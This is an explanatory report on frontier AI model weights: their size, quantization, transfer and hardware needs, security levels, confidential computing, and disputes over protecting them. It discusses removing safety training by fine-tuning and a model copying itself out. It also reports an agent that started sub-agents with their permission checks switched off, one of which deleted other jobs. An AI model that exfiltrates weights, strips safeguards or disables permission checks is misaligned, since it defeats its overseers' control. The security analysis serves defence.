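# The size of frontier model weights: why they are hard to protect and move, and who needs direct access to them

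## What model weights are, and the difference between using and holding them

An AI model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine what the model does with any input. Developers store them in a file, which a computer loads into memory to run the model. The file for a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability available at the time, can be terabytes in size. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, keep the weights of their best models to themselves and sell access to the models over the internet. Other developers, such as the Chinese company Moonshot, publish their weights for anyone to download. It matters who has a copy because anyone with one and suitable hardware can run the model without its developer.

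Each of the numbers is also called a parameter. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes weights as parameters that represent the strength of the connections between nodes in a network. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organisation RAND, set the terms for most later work on the subject. It counts every learnable parameter as a weight, as we do here.

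A very small model shows how training produces such numbers. Suppose a courier firm wants to predict how long a delivery will take, and its model is one line of arithmetic:

minutes = a × kilometres + b × stops

The weights are a and b. Their values before training are arbitrary, and in this example both start at 1. The firm's records include a trip of 4 kilometres with 2 stops that took 20 minutes. The model predicts 4 + 2 = 6 minutes, which is 14 too few. The training procedure raises each weight a little, in proportion to the error and to the input that the weight multiplies. With a step size of 0.01, a rises by 0.01 × 14 × 4 = 0.56 and b by 0.01 × 14 × 2 = 0.28. The prediction for the same trip is now 8.8 minutes, which is closer to 20. After thousands of corrections over many trips, the weights might settle at a = 3.5 and b = 3, which gives the correct 20 minutes. The firm could then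 delete its records and the model would work as before, because everything it got from them is in the two weights.

A language model has billions of weights instead of two. In the main part of its training, it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text, and its weights are corrected on the same principle.

Running a trained model to produce output is called inference, and it requires all the weights to be available. In the courier's formula, someone who knows a but not b can get as far as 14 minutes but can't finish the calculation. A language model has many layers, and each layer's results are the inputs to the next, so a missing block of weights spoils every later result. The whole calculation repeats for each new token. Some models use only a portion of their weights for any one token, but that portion changes from token to token, so the rest must remain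 available. Providers therefore keep the full set loaded in the fast memory of accelerators (GPUs and similar chips).

### Using a model and holding it

A customer who rings the courier firm for an estimate is using its model. Someone who has read the weights, 3.5 and 3, off the firm's computer holds the model and can work out estimates without ringing the firm.

Users of commercial AI reach a model through an API (application programming interface), which sends their requests to the provider's machines and returns only the outputs. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) similarly defines a closed model as one that takes in text, processes it by a hidden procedure and returns text. That procedure may include steps before and after the model itself. The paper's definition of an open-weight model requires the complete weights, a description of the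 architecture (the structure into which the weights fit) and enough code to run the model on any input. In this report, direct access means the ability to read or copy the weights themselves. A holder is a person or organisation with direct access to a copy, whether by building the model, licensing it, downloading it or stealing it.

Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compared a model to a helper in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. He said some companies control your dealings with the helper, while others let you take it home.

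Someone who holds a model's weights can run it on private hardware, where the developer cannot see their requests. A provider can read the requests that pass through its API. CBS News reports that Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and that it banned and reported accounts engaged in misuse. Anthropic could do this partly because the model ran on a system it oversaw.

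A holder can also change the weights by training the model further. Much of this training is ordinary and useful, such as adapting a model to a specialised task, but it can also affect developers' safeguards against harmful use. Refusal training, which teaches a model to turn down harmful requests, is stored in the weights, so a copy includes it and further training can change it. Filters, monitoring and account checks run outside the model, so a copy of the weights comes without them.

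Safety training is cheap to remove. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects older experiments, including one in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. The paper also cites Zhan and colleagues, who stripped protections from a closed model without holding its weights, using an API that let customers fine-tune it. A provider can close that route or cut off the customer, but it has no such control over a copy on someone else's machine.

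Safeguards can also block legitimate work. When OpenAI agents hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, Hugging Face tried to investigate using advanced closed models, but their guardrails misclassified the investigation as an attack and blocked it. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead, according to CBS News.

Finally, a holder can copy the weights and pass them on. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls open-weight releases one-directional, because a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back afterward. If someone stole the weights and published them, that would be equally irreversible, and the developer would not have chosen it.

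### Why the weights are worth stealing

Copying a model's weights costs far less than training the model. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) refers to billions of dollars in investment for today's most powerful models. That spending on chips, data and staff produces one set of numbers, the weights. A thief can copy them for the price of storage and transmission, and the owner may not notice because the original stays in place.

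Using the copy also costs comparatively little. RAND estimated that inference cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, the $78 million spent on training GPT-4 would have bought more than 15 trillion tokens of output. The thief would also need the architecture, but RAND considered it harder to keep secret than the weights and thought an attacker might infer it from the structure of the weights.

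Unlike most of a developer's secrets, weights are also a single identifiable thing. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) contrasts them with the know-how behind a model, which is spread across source code, documents, experimental systems and people's heads, and some of which can leak in a brief conversation. Nobody can memorize a frontier model's weights, but a thief who gets the file has the finished product and doesn't need to work out how to build it.

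It is less certain how much of a lead a theft would transfer. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that it could erase years of technological advantage, but *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes open-weight models catching up with closed ones in only a few months, which suggests that a stolen model would soon lose much of its value. These claims are easier to reconcile if the stolen model is unreleased. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for the strongest protection, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) expect the value of frontier models to come increasingly from automating research inside the company, more than from serving customers. A rival that obtained such a model could use it to build the next one, so even a few months' lead would matter a good deal.

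The theft of model weights is a public concern as well as a commercial one. Alper, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, reports on letters in which the US congressman Ro Khanna told the heads of five AI companies that the theft of an advanced model's weights by a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity, and that theft by China could wipe out the American lead in AI. Alper notes that few such thefts are known, and RAND counted one model, arguably two, that had leaked irreversibly when it was among the most capable of its time.

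### Who wants access

Most people and businesses want answers from a model, which an API provides. Some businesses want the model on their own premises. RAND treats this as a separate environment to protect, because another organisation then runs the model independently.

Thiergart and colleagues list training, inference, fine-tuning and mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) as the work inside a developer whose systems need direct access to the weights. The people who do this work need less access than the systems do. RAND observed that most uses do not require reading the full weights, so a developer can put a restricted interface between its staff and the file. However, the speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, said that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops.

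Cloud companies are involved because they own or operate many of the machines that run models, even if they have no interest in the weights themselves. Auditors want to test a developer's statements about a model. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, has called for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Such access could range from a better API to a copy of the weights. Governments are at once customers who may want a model inside a classified network, overseers, and the most capable thieves.

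### The five security levels

Possible thieves differ so much that calling a system "secure" means little without saying which attackers it can stop. RAND drew on interviews with 32 experts to set out five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the kind of attacker a system at that level should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker | Who that includes |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted "spray and pray" attacks |
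| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy opportunities | Skilled individuals; capable groups making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Leading criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading state cyber organisations in their standard operations | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, the best of which can mount over 100 such operations a year |
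| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | The handful of operations on which such a state concentrates its resources |

The step from SL4 to SL5 is large. Thiergart and colleagues describe the SL5 attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, who spend years and up to $1 billion on the operation. RAND is also more cautious about SL5. It says a system at any of the lower four levels can "likely" thwart its attacker, but that an SL5 system could "plausibly" be claimed to thwart most such operations. In 2024 RAND judged that no developer could yet reach SL5. Daily Sabah, citing the Financial Times, reports that assessments in late 2026 put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3.

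The levels are cumulative, so SL4 includes every measure from SL1 to SL3. They also cover every route to the weights, so a developer with excellent network security has not reached a high level if a thief could take a forgotten second copy from a poorly guarded server. RAND's experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed sharply about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The upper levels are therefore best read as informed targets that have had little testing.

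RAND built the scale on the assumption that frontier models are large and will get larger, which it reasoned makes copying or theft "easier to monitor or prevent". Anthropic made a similar argument in May 2025, when it announced new protections for its model Claude Opus 4. The company had begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems that contain its weights, and it called their size a "security advantage", since a thief must get a very large file out through a connection that the developer can slow and monitor.

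Large weights take a thief longer to copy out of a developer's network, but they also add to the chips, cables and machines that the developer has to guard when it runs the model to earn money. Weights that are too large for one accelerator have to be spread over several, and serving many users means loading more copies on more machines. Thiergart and colleagues point out that data is unencrypted in the accelerators' cores and memory during computation, and they call for encryption on the links between chips because an attacker could intercept the data sent over them.

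## How large the files are and what it takes to move and run them

The size of a weights file is the number of parameters multiplied by the number of bytes per parameter. Developers have traditionally used 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per parameter, so a model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 trillion bytes, or 2 terabytes (TB). At 8 bits per parameter the same model takes up 1 TB, and at 4 bits it takes up 0.5 TB. According to Spheron, a company that rents out computing power, Moonshot's Kimi K2 models had a trillion parameters, and their successor, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion.

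### Fewer bits per parameter

Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit number only 16, so quantization rounds each weight to the nearest available value. Weights in one part of a model can be far larger than in another, so common formats divide them into small blocks and store a scaling factor for each block.

If a block contains the weights 0.11, −0.32, 0.58 and 0.07 and its scale is 0.1, the file stores the whole numbers 1, −3, 6 and 1. The computer multiplies these by the scale to get 0.1, −0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Each result is close to the original, but the first and last weights are now identical, so the model has lost whatever depended on the difference between them.

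Storing weights with fewer bits often lowers a model's test scores only slightly. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) compares 8-bit and 4-bit versions of a South Korean model. The minimum memory needed to run it fell from 646 gigabytes (GB) to 370 GB, and its average score over eleven tests fell from 78.95 to 78.19. Scores on the two mathematics tests fell most, by about 2.5 points each. The tests mostly used short questions, so they are weak evidence of how rounding errors might add up over a long task.

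The memory fell by less than half because the developers reduced only the weights in the model's experts to 4 bits each. Experts are parallel blocks of weights within a layer, and the model selects a few of them for each token. Most of the largest open-weight models now use experts.

A developer can also apply the rounding during training, so that the model adapts to it. Moonshot did this in the later stages of training K3, so its published file is already 4-bit. In a discussion on Moonshot AI's page for the model, someone who runs a hardware guide overlooked this and calculated that quantizing K3 to 4 bits would let it run on eight NVIDIA H100 accelerators. Another user pointed out that eight H100s have 640 GB of memory in total, while the model would still take up about 1,540 GB.

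Quantization can go below 4 bits. A user called Qtum has posted versions of K3, including one at roughly 1.6 bits per parameter, which would shrink the file to around 0.55 TB. Rounding this coarsely usually reduces accuracy much more than going from 8 bits to 4 does.

### The files of current models

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card describes K3 as the first open model in the three-trillion-parameter class. The cloud company Hyperstack downloaded K3's weights in July 2026, and the file's 96 parts totaled 1,560.94 GB.

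At 4 bits each, 2.8 trillion parameters would take up only 1,400 GB. The files are larger partly because K3's format stores a one-byte scale for every 32 parameters, which adds nearly 90 GB. The rest of the difference comes from weights stored at higher precision. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* deployment guide lists 4 bits for the experts and 16 for the other parts of the model. Storing about 50 billion parameters at 16 bits instead of 4 would account for the remaining 70 GB or so.

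DeepSeek says V4 Pro, the larger of its two V4 models, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. According to FriendliAI, which reprints DeepSeek's table of models, the experts are stored at 4 bits per parameter and most of the rest at 8 bits. The parameters outside the experts are used for every token, so there are at most about 49 billion of them. The file is therefore an estimated 0.8 to 0.9 TB.

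Files have grown more slowly than parameter counts. DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025, had 671 billion parameters, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). At 8 bits each, those parameters take up about 0.67 TB. V4 Pro has more than twice as many parameters, but its file is perhaps a quarter larger.

Developers of closed models seldom publish either number. In February 2026 Anthropic referred to "multi-terabyte model weights", which indicates the file size but not the parameter count. A 2 TB file could contain one trillion parameters at 16 bits or nearly four trillion at 4 bits. K3 allows an indirect comparison, because it was close to the best closed models when it came out. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* notes that K3 was second only to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on one test of office work. A file of about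 1.5 TB can therefore contain a model near the frontier, although a closed model with similar scores could be much larger or smaller.

### Why a training checkpoint is larger

During training, a developer regularly saves a checkpoint, a snapshot from which training can resume after a fault. A full checkpoint contains the weights and the optimizer state, a running record that the training procedure uses to decide how much to change each weight.

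In the courier firm's model, a single trip raised the weight a by 0.56. Training procedures for large models smooth out such corrections. The widely used procedure Adam keeps two extra numbers for every weight, usually at 4 bytes each: an average of its recent corrections and an average of their squares. Many developers also keep a more precise 4-byte copy of each weight, because a very small correction would be lost to rounding if added to a 16-bit number. With the 2-byte weight itself, the total is 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 TB for the trillion-parameter model.

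The exact multiple varies. For V4, DeepSeek used Muon, a procedure that needs only one running average for most weights. That would reduce the checkpoint to about 10 TB if the other choices stayed the same.

Someone can run the model without the optimizer state, using only the 2 TB of weights or a 4-bit version that takes 0.5 TB. A developer's storage may contain many large checkpoints from a single training run, but the file most useful to a thief is among the smallest.

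### Moving the file

Transfer time is the size of the file divided by the speed of the connection. Network speeds are measured in bits per second and a byte is 8 bits, so 2 TB is 16 trillion bits. An ordinary home connection of 100 megabits per second (Mbit/s) takes 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, to transfer that much. The table gives the times for the trillion-parameter model as a 4-bit file, a 16-bit file and a full checkpoint.

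| Connection | 0.5 TB | 2 TB | 14 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Mbit/s | 11 hours | 44 hours | 13 days |
| 1 Gbit/s | 1.1 hours | 4.4 hours | 31 hours |
| 100 Gbit/s | 40 seconds | 2 minutes 40 seconds | 19 minutes |

These are minimum times, because real connections rarely run at full speed throughout and slow drives at either end can limit the transfer. Many home connections are much slower at sending than at receiving. Even so, a household with a 100 Mbit/s download connection could download K3 in about a day and a half.

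Data centres have connections as fast as the bottom row of the table, or faster. Discoverer's *Serving Kimi K2.5 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM* lists the parts of an NVIDIA server with eight accelerators and ten network ports of 400 Gbit/s each. A single port could carry 2 TB in 40 seconds. Developers need links this fast because otherwise every new inference server would wait hours for its weights. A thief who gets into such a network and has a fast connection out of it can finish copying the weights before anyone has looked into an alert, unless the developer caps how much data may leave.

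A thief may not need the network. The same server has eight data drives of 3.84 TB each, any one of which could hold the 2 TB file. Copying the file to a pocket-sized portable drive at 1 GB per second takes about 33 minutes.

### Running the model

Storage for 2 TB is cheap, but the same amount of accelerator memory is expensive. A running model also needs more memory than its weights take up, because it keeps intermediate results for the tokens in each conversation. vLLM's *Kimi K2.6* deployment guide gives about 640 GB of accelerator memory for a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits, compared with 500 GB for a file with nothing but 4-bit weights. (vLLM is a widely used program for running models.)

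No single accelerator has that much memory. NVIDIA's B300, among the largest available, has 288 GB (vLLM, 2026), so K3 has to be spread over several. The options below come from vLLM, cloud companies and the discussion on Moonshot's page.

| Hardware for K3 | Total memory | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 8 B200s, one server | 1,536 GB | About 25 GB too small to load the weights |
| 8 B300s, one server | 2,304 GB | Fits, with about 740 GB to spare |
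| 16 B200s, two or more servers | 3,072 GB | Fits |
| 32 H100s, four servers | 2,560 GB | Fits, on chips two generations older than the B300 |

vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) says that the model can "barely fit" on the single server with B300s. The spare memory limits how much text the model can work with and how many people can use it at once. K3 can handle a million tokens in one conversation, but Runpod, another cloud company, got only 128,000 on one such server with its settings. For real traffic, vLLM recommends several servers.

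There are two main ways to split a model across machines, and the courier's formula illustrates the first. One machine holds the weight a and calculates 3.5 × 4 = 14 minutes for the distance. A second machine holds b and calculates 3 × 2 = 6 minutes for the stops. They exchange their results and add them to get 20. In a language model, the accelerators must do this in every layer, for every token, so this method needs very fast links. The second method gives each machine a run of consecutive layers, so data crosses between machines only where one run ends and the next begins.

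Lambda combined the two to run one copy of K3 on 16 accelerators. It gave each server a share of the layers and split each layer across that server's eight accelerators. This suits the hardware, because links inside a server are much faster than links between servers. In the server that Discoverer describes, each accelerator's internal link carries about nine times as much data as one network port.

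Loading the weights takes minutes. Hyperstack had a working service eleven minutes after starting K3 on 32 H100s, while Runpod allows an hour for the whole setup of a server. A server with eight current accelerators draws around 10 to 15 kilowatts, several times what an ordinary wall socket can supply, and needs enough cooling to remove the heat this produces.

Users on Moonshot's page estimated that suitable hardware would cost $550,000 to $1.5 million new, or about $350,000 second-hand. Renting is much easier to afford. Hyperstack rents 32 H100s for $64 an hour, and Runpod charges about $72 an hour for a server with eight B300s, which comes to about $1,700 a day or $630,000 for a year of continuous use.

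For most customers an API is still cheaper. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for K3, so the $72 that rents a server for an hour would buy 4.8 million. To match that price on output alone, the server would have to produce more than 1,300 tokens per second around the clock. vLLM measured 118 tokens per second for a single user on 16 accelerators, or 370 when a small model predicted several tokens ahead. A server only approaches the API's price when it has many users at once, and a firm with a few dozen employees would leave it idle most of the time.

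### Having the file without being able to use it

A laptop with a 2 TB drive can store all of K3, a near-frontier model, but would run it too slowly for most uses. With 16 GB of memory, the laptop can load only about one percent of the weights at a time and has to read the rest from the drive as it needs them. K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token (NVIDIA, 2026), which take up at least 52 GB at 4 bits each. A fast laptop drive reads about 5 GB per second, so each token would take around ten seconds and a 500-word answer about two hours.

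Organisations can overcome the cost of hardware more easily than individuals can. Anyone who can spend $72 an hour and find a company willing to rent out the server can run K3 properly, and a criminal syndicate or an intelligence service could do the same with a stolen model of similar size. On RAND's scale, the cost mainly holds back the amateurs at SL1. A thief with one server could use the model for its own research or hacking, but would need many more servers to offer it to a large public.

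The hardware obstacle is getting smaller for individuals too. One user on Moonshot's page recommended running K3 on a cluster of sixteen DGX Sparks, small desktop computers made by NVIDIA, at about $100,000 including networking. The cluster would be slower than data-centre hardware but would use much less power. The user had connected sixteen Sparks before but did not yet have K3 running on such a cluster.

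Using a smaller model saves more memory. DeepSeek's V4 Flash has about 285 billion parameters, so with its mix of 4-bit and 8-bit weights it should take up roughly 0.15 TB, which fits on a single B300. According to the description reprinted by FriendliAI, Flash reasons about as well as V4 Pro when given more time to think, but is slightly weaker on factual knowledge and the most complex multi-step tasks. A model with 8 billion parameters takes only 4 GB at 4 bits and runs on an ordinary laptop, but it is far less capable than any of these models.

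### Moving a model to Los Alamos

The best-documented delivery of a closed model to a customer's own computer took place at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons. In January 2025, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* that it would work with Microsoft to install o1 or another o-series reasoning model on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer that scientists from the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories would also use. Venado was to move to a classified network, where its users could not send requests to OpenAI's servers, so the laboratory needed its own copy of the weights.

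In May 2025, OpenAI representatives brought the weights of o3 to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases with an armed escort, according to Joshua Keating, who visited the lab for Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. OpenAI has not published the size of o3, but a 2 TB file would fit on one drive, so the briefcases and guards were presumably there to prevent theft rather than because the file was too big to send.

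Carrying drives is also a fast way to move data. If the journey from San Francisco took eight hours, a 2 TB file in a briefcase would have travelled at an average of about 560 Mbit/s, and eight full drives of 3.84 TB each at 8.5 Gbit/s. A thief who leaves a building with a drive can move data at similar rates, unaffected by limits on network traffic.

Venado had far more memory than it needed to run the model. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) lists 2,560 NVIDIA Grace Hopper chips in the machine. Each has an accelerator with at least 96 GB of fast memory, so 21 chips, less than one percent of the total, could hold a 2 TB model. The head of the laboratory's computing division told Keating that demand was overwhelming from the start, so serving its staff would take more than 21 chips.

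On 28 August 2025 the laboratory announced that Venado was running o3 and had moved to a classified network earlier that year. Vox dates the move to August. The move cut off some unclassified research projects that had been using the machine, which is one reason the laboratory planned two new supercomputers. Scientists with access to Venado now use o3 from their desktops much as other people use ChatGPT. Venado has no internet connection, so installing a newer model requires another delivery of weights.

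## Why weights are hard to protect while a model is in service

A commercial model has to be available to anyone with an account, so its provider keeps the weights loaded on many machines that exchange data with the outside world all day. Each machine needs the weights in a form its chips can calculate with, and a thief could use them in that form too. By contrast, the o3 weights at Los Alamos are on one machine with no internet connection, inside a guarded laboratory.

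### From storage to the chip

The weights pass through several places between the end of training and the first response to a customer. The table shows a typical route, though details vary between providers.

| Where the weights are | Usual form | Who or what could reach them |
|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | Readable in memory, encrypted on drives | Researchers, their programs and AI agents, administrators of the cluster |
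| Central storage | Encrypted | Any person or program with permission to fetch the decryption key |
| Network link to a data centre | Encrypted | Whoever controls the machine at either end; someone who taps the cable gets scrambled data |
| Drive in an inference server | Encrypted | Administrators of the server; someone who removes the drive gets scrambled data |
| The server's main memory, during loading | Readable | The operating system, the cloud company's control software, and anyone who takes over either |
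| Accelerator memory | Readable | The inference program and its drivers, and anyone who takes them over |

An outsider has to become one of the people or programs in the last column, or take control of one. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report sorts the ways of doing this into six groups, including breaking into an employee's laptop, tampering with software or hardware before it reaches the company, and using a minor account to gain access to a more powerful one.

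The programs in that column now include AI agents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes weight security among the company's safeguards against its own models, and considers the danger of a model copying itself out. It also describes an employee giving an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started more agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's review of the document, staff found out only because of the deletions. Anthropic believes the agent made a mistake, but has no monitoring record to confirm it. Nothing suggests that the agents copied any weights, but they had more freedom on that cluster than anyone intended.

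### Encryption at rest, in transit and in use

Encryption at rest scrambles the data on a drive so that only someone with the right key can read it. It works well against a thief who pulls a drive out of a rack, but less well against one who takes over an account. A server must obtain the key every time it loads the model, so if the stolen account has permission to load the model, the key service will give the thief the key too.

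Encryption in transit protects data on a network, but its long-term strength has recently come into doubt. ProtoThema reports that the US National Security Agency warned in December 2026 about AI companies' undisclosed discoveries, amid concern that AI could solve the mathematical problems behind some encryption methods. US authorities said the risk was neither immediate nor widespread. Foreign intelligence services may already be recording encrypted traffic to read later. Weights are a fairly poor target for this because a model can lose much of its lead within months, while a diplomatic cable can stay sensitive for decades. A more direct danger would be a break in the digital signatures that people and machines use to prove their identity, since these signatures often depend on the same kinds of mathematics.

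Encryption is hardest to apply in use, while the model is running. Suppose the courier firm disguises its weight a = 3.5 by adding a secret number, 50, and gives its computer only the sum, 53.5. For a trip of 4 kilometres, the computer calculates 53.5 × 4 = 214 minutes, which is useless to a customer. Someone who knows the secret number can subtract 50 × 4 = 200 to get the correct time, 14 minutes.

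Homomorphic encryption is a far more secure version of this trick, in which a computer calculates with scrambled numbers and the key holder unscrambles only the result. It works best for addition and multiplication, but a language model also performs other operations between its layers, and running a large one entirely this way would be at least thousands of times slower. Providers therefore decrypt the weights before the chips use them.

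Banks and other organisations have long used hardware security modules to protect cryptographic keys while the keys are in use. A module is a sealed device that does every calculation involving the key and can erase it if someone opens the case. Other computers send the module a document to sign and get back the signature, but never the key. A model served through an API is used in much the same way, but a key may be only 32 bytes long.

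A 2 TB weights file is 62.5 billion times larger than that key, and the chips have to read many gigabytes of it for every token (at least 52 GB for Kimi K3). No sealed device comes close to that capacity or speed. For a frontier model, the equivalent of the sealed device is one or more racks of accelerators, with cooling, network cables and technicians to replace failed parts. If a provider runs 1,000 copies of a model, each on 16 accelerators, then 16,000 accelerators hold readable weights.

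Size does help the defender somewhat when a model is split across accelerators. If it is split evenly over 16, someone who reads the memory of one gets only a sixteenth of the weights. But all copies of the model in service are identical, so a thief can collect the missing pieces from any of them. A server that has just loaded the model may also have the whole file on its drive.

### Confidential computing

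Confidential computing is meant to make ordinary data-centre hardware behave more like the sealed device. Cloud companies divide their servers into virtual machines, each of which works like a separate computer for one customer. The software that manages these virtual machines can normally read every customer's memory. With confidential computing, the processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key that never leaves the chip. The cloud company can still switch the virtual machine off, but it can read the memory only in encrypted form.

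NVIDIA extended this protection to accelerators with the H100. In its confidential mode, the chip blocks the cloud company's software from reading accelerator memory, and data travels encrypted between the processor and the accelerator. The weights are still unencrypted in the accelerator's memory. NVIDIA relies on this memory being in the same package as the chip, where it is hard to attach a probe.

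Before sending a distant machine the key to the weights, the developer also needs to know that these protections are switched on. The machine proves this through attestation. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into each chip and issues a certificate for it. When the machine starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the software and settings it has loaded, which would change if even one character of the software did. The developer's key server then sends the machine a fresh random number, and the machine returns it with the fingerprint, both signed with the chip's secret key.

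The key server checks that the signature matches the manufacturer's certificate and that the fingerprint is on the developer's list of approved software. The random number shows that the reply isn't a recording of an older one. The accelerator goes through a similar check. The server sends the decryption key only if everything matches, and in a form that only the protected virtual machine can open.

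Confidential computing mainly keeps out the machine's owner and operator, and any hacker who has taken over their software. The inference program still handles readable weights inside the protected area, so a flaw in that program can expose them. An employee who can add software to the approved list could also let in a program that copies the weights.

Confidential mode slows models only slightly, at least smaller ones. Zhu and colleagues tested the H100 in 2024 and found that the mode slowed typical language-model requests by less than 7 percent, and that the slowdown almost disappeared for the largest models and longest texts they tried. Most of the delay came from encrypting data moving between the processor and the accelerator. The weights are sent once, when the model loads, and afterwards only requests and answers have to cross. A larger model spends more of its time calculating inside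 the accelerator, so the delay is a smaller share of the total time.

Those tests used models that fit on one accelerator. A frontier model also sends data between accelerators in every layer, and the H100 does not encrypt its fast links to other accelerators. NVIDIA added that encryption in the next generation, Blackwell, and says it has almost no effect on speed.

The more serious doubts concern people with physical access to the hardware. In October 2025, academic teams published three attacks, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that use a small device placed between a server's processor and its memory. The equipment cost about $50 to $1,000. The TEE.fail team obtained signing keys that current Intel and AMD servers use for attestation. With such a key, an attacker can make an unprotected machine pass attestation, and a developer's key server would then send the decryption key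 to a machine whose memory the attacker can read. The team showed that this also undermined the attestation of NVIDIA's accelerators.

These attacks work partly because modern servers have so much memory. Earlier designs protected only a small region of memory, and checked that nobody had altered it or restored old contents. When chip makers extended encryption to the whole memory of large servers, they dropped some of those checks to preserve speed. Intel and AMD responded that they do not promise protection against physical attacks of this kind. The developer therefore has to rely on the building owner's locks, cameras and staff.

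### Why the copies multiply

A frontier model often runs on servers belonging to another company, or several. Anthropic's February report lists four ways for customers to reach Claude Opus 4.6, then its best model: Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex, Microsoft's Azure and Anthropic's own service. Versions of Claude for national security work run on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. Older models also remain available through the four public channels, and some still require the same level of protection as Opus 4.6.

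Each cloud company also has groups of data centres, called regions, in many parts of the world. Customers want a region nearby for fast responses, and some need their data to stay in a particular country. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, inferred from the long lists of regions offering Claude that its weights must be in many Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres.

Anthropic also runs Claude on three types of chip: NVIDIA's accelerators, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Each type needs its own software and its own way of dividing up the weights, so engineers can't simply reuse a protection built for one type on another.

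The chance of a break-in rises with the number of sites that hold the weights. Suppose a developer keeps its weights at 30 sites, each with a 1 percent chance per year of a break-in that reaches them. If the sites are independent, the chance of at least one such break-in in a year is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 percent. These figures are invented, and real sites are not independent because they share software and administrators. A single flaw could therefore expose the weights at many of them at once.

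Servers running a widely available model can also expose a restricted one to theft. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5 to the public but offers Claude Mythos 5 by invitation only, because of its hacking ability. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the two have identical weights, but Fable 5 has more filters around it. A thief who copied the weights from a server running Fable 5 would therefore have Mythos 5.

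A developer can limit the number of copies of a model by not selling it. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and that it doesn't plan to release. Model 2 needs no servers for the public, but it would also be more valuable to a thief. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, wrote that its theft would be extremely bad and criticised Anthropic for leaving state attackers out of its security target.

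### Are a cloud company's staff insiders?

In November 2025, when Microsoft began to offer Claude, Habryka accused Anthropic of breaking its security commitments. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it promises for more capable models, required its best models to meet a standard called ASL-3. Under that standard, Anthropic promised strong protection against most attackers, including corporate espionage teams. Habryka argued that Amazon, Google and Microsoft have the skills to field such teams, and that a senior executive at any of them could give one almost unlimited physical access to servers with Claude's weights in memory. He concluded that a competent team could then extract the weights, so Anthropic was not protected against some of the attackers it had named.

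Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applies ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deploys its models, including clouds, but said he couldn't discuss specific partners. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said Habryka's scenario was outside the policy's scope. An update in May 2025 had excluded "sophisticated insiders", whom the policy defined as insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights.

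The dispute then centred on what "insider" meant. Habryka had taken it to mean people who work at Anthropic, perhaps 50 to 100 of whom would have that kind of access. He estimated that the exception would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people if the word included the staff of cloud companies. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access to the weights. He said he had meant authorised access to the weights, and was not sure why the policy referred to access to systems.

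Habryka thought this clarification strengthened his case. A data-centre manager normally has no permission to read Claude's weights but can reach the machines. Under Karnofsky's reading, the manager would therefore not count as a sophisticated insider, and the promise of protection would cover theft by the manager. Karnofsky guessed that such people would find it quite difficult to get the weights out, but was not personally confident of this. He said he would push for clearer wording in the next version of the policy.

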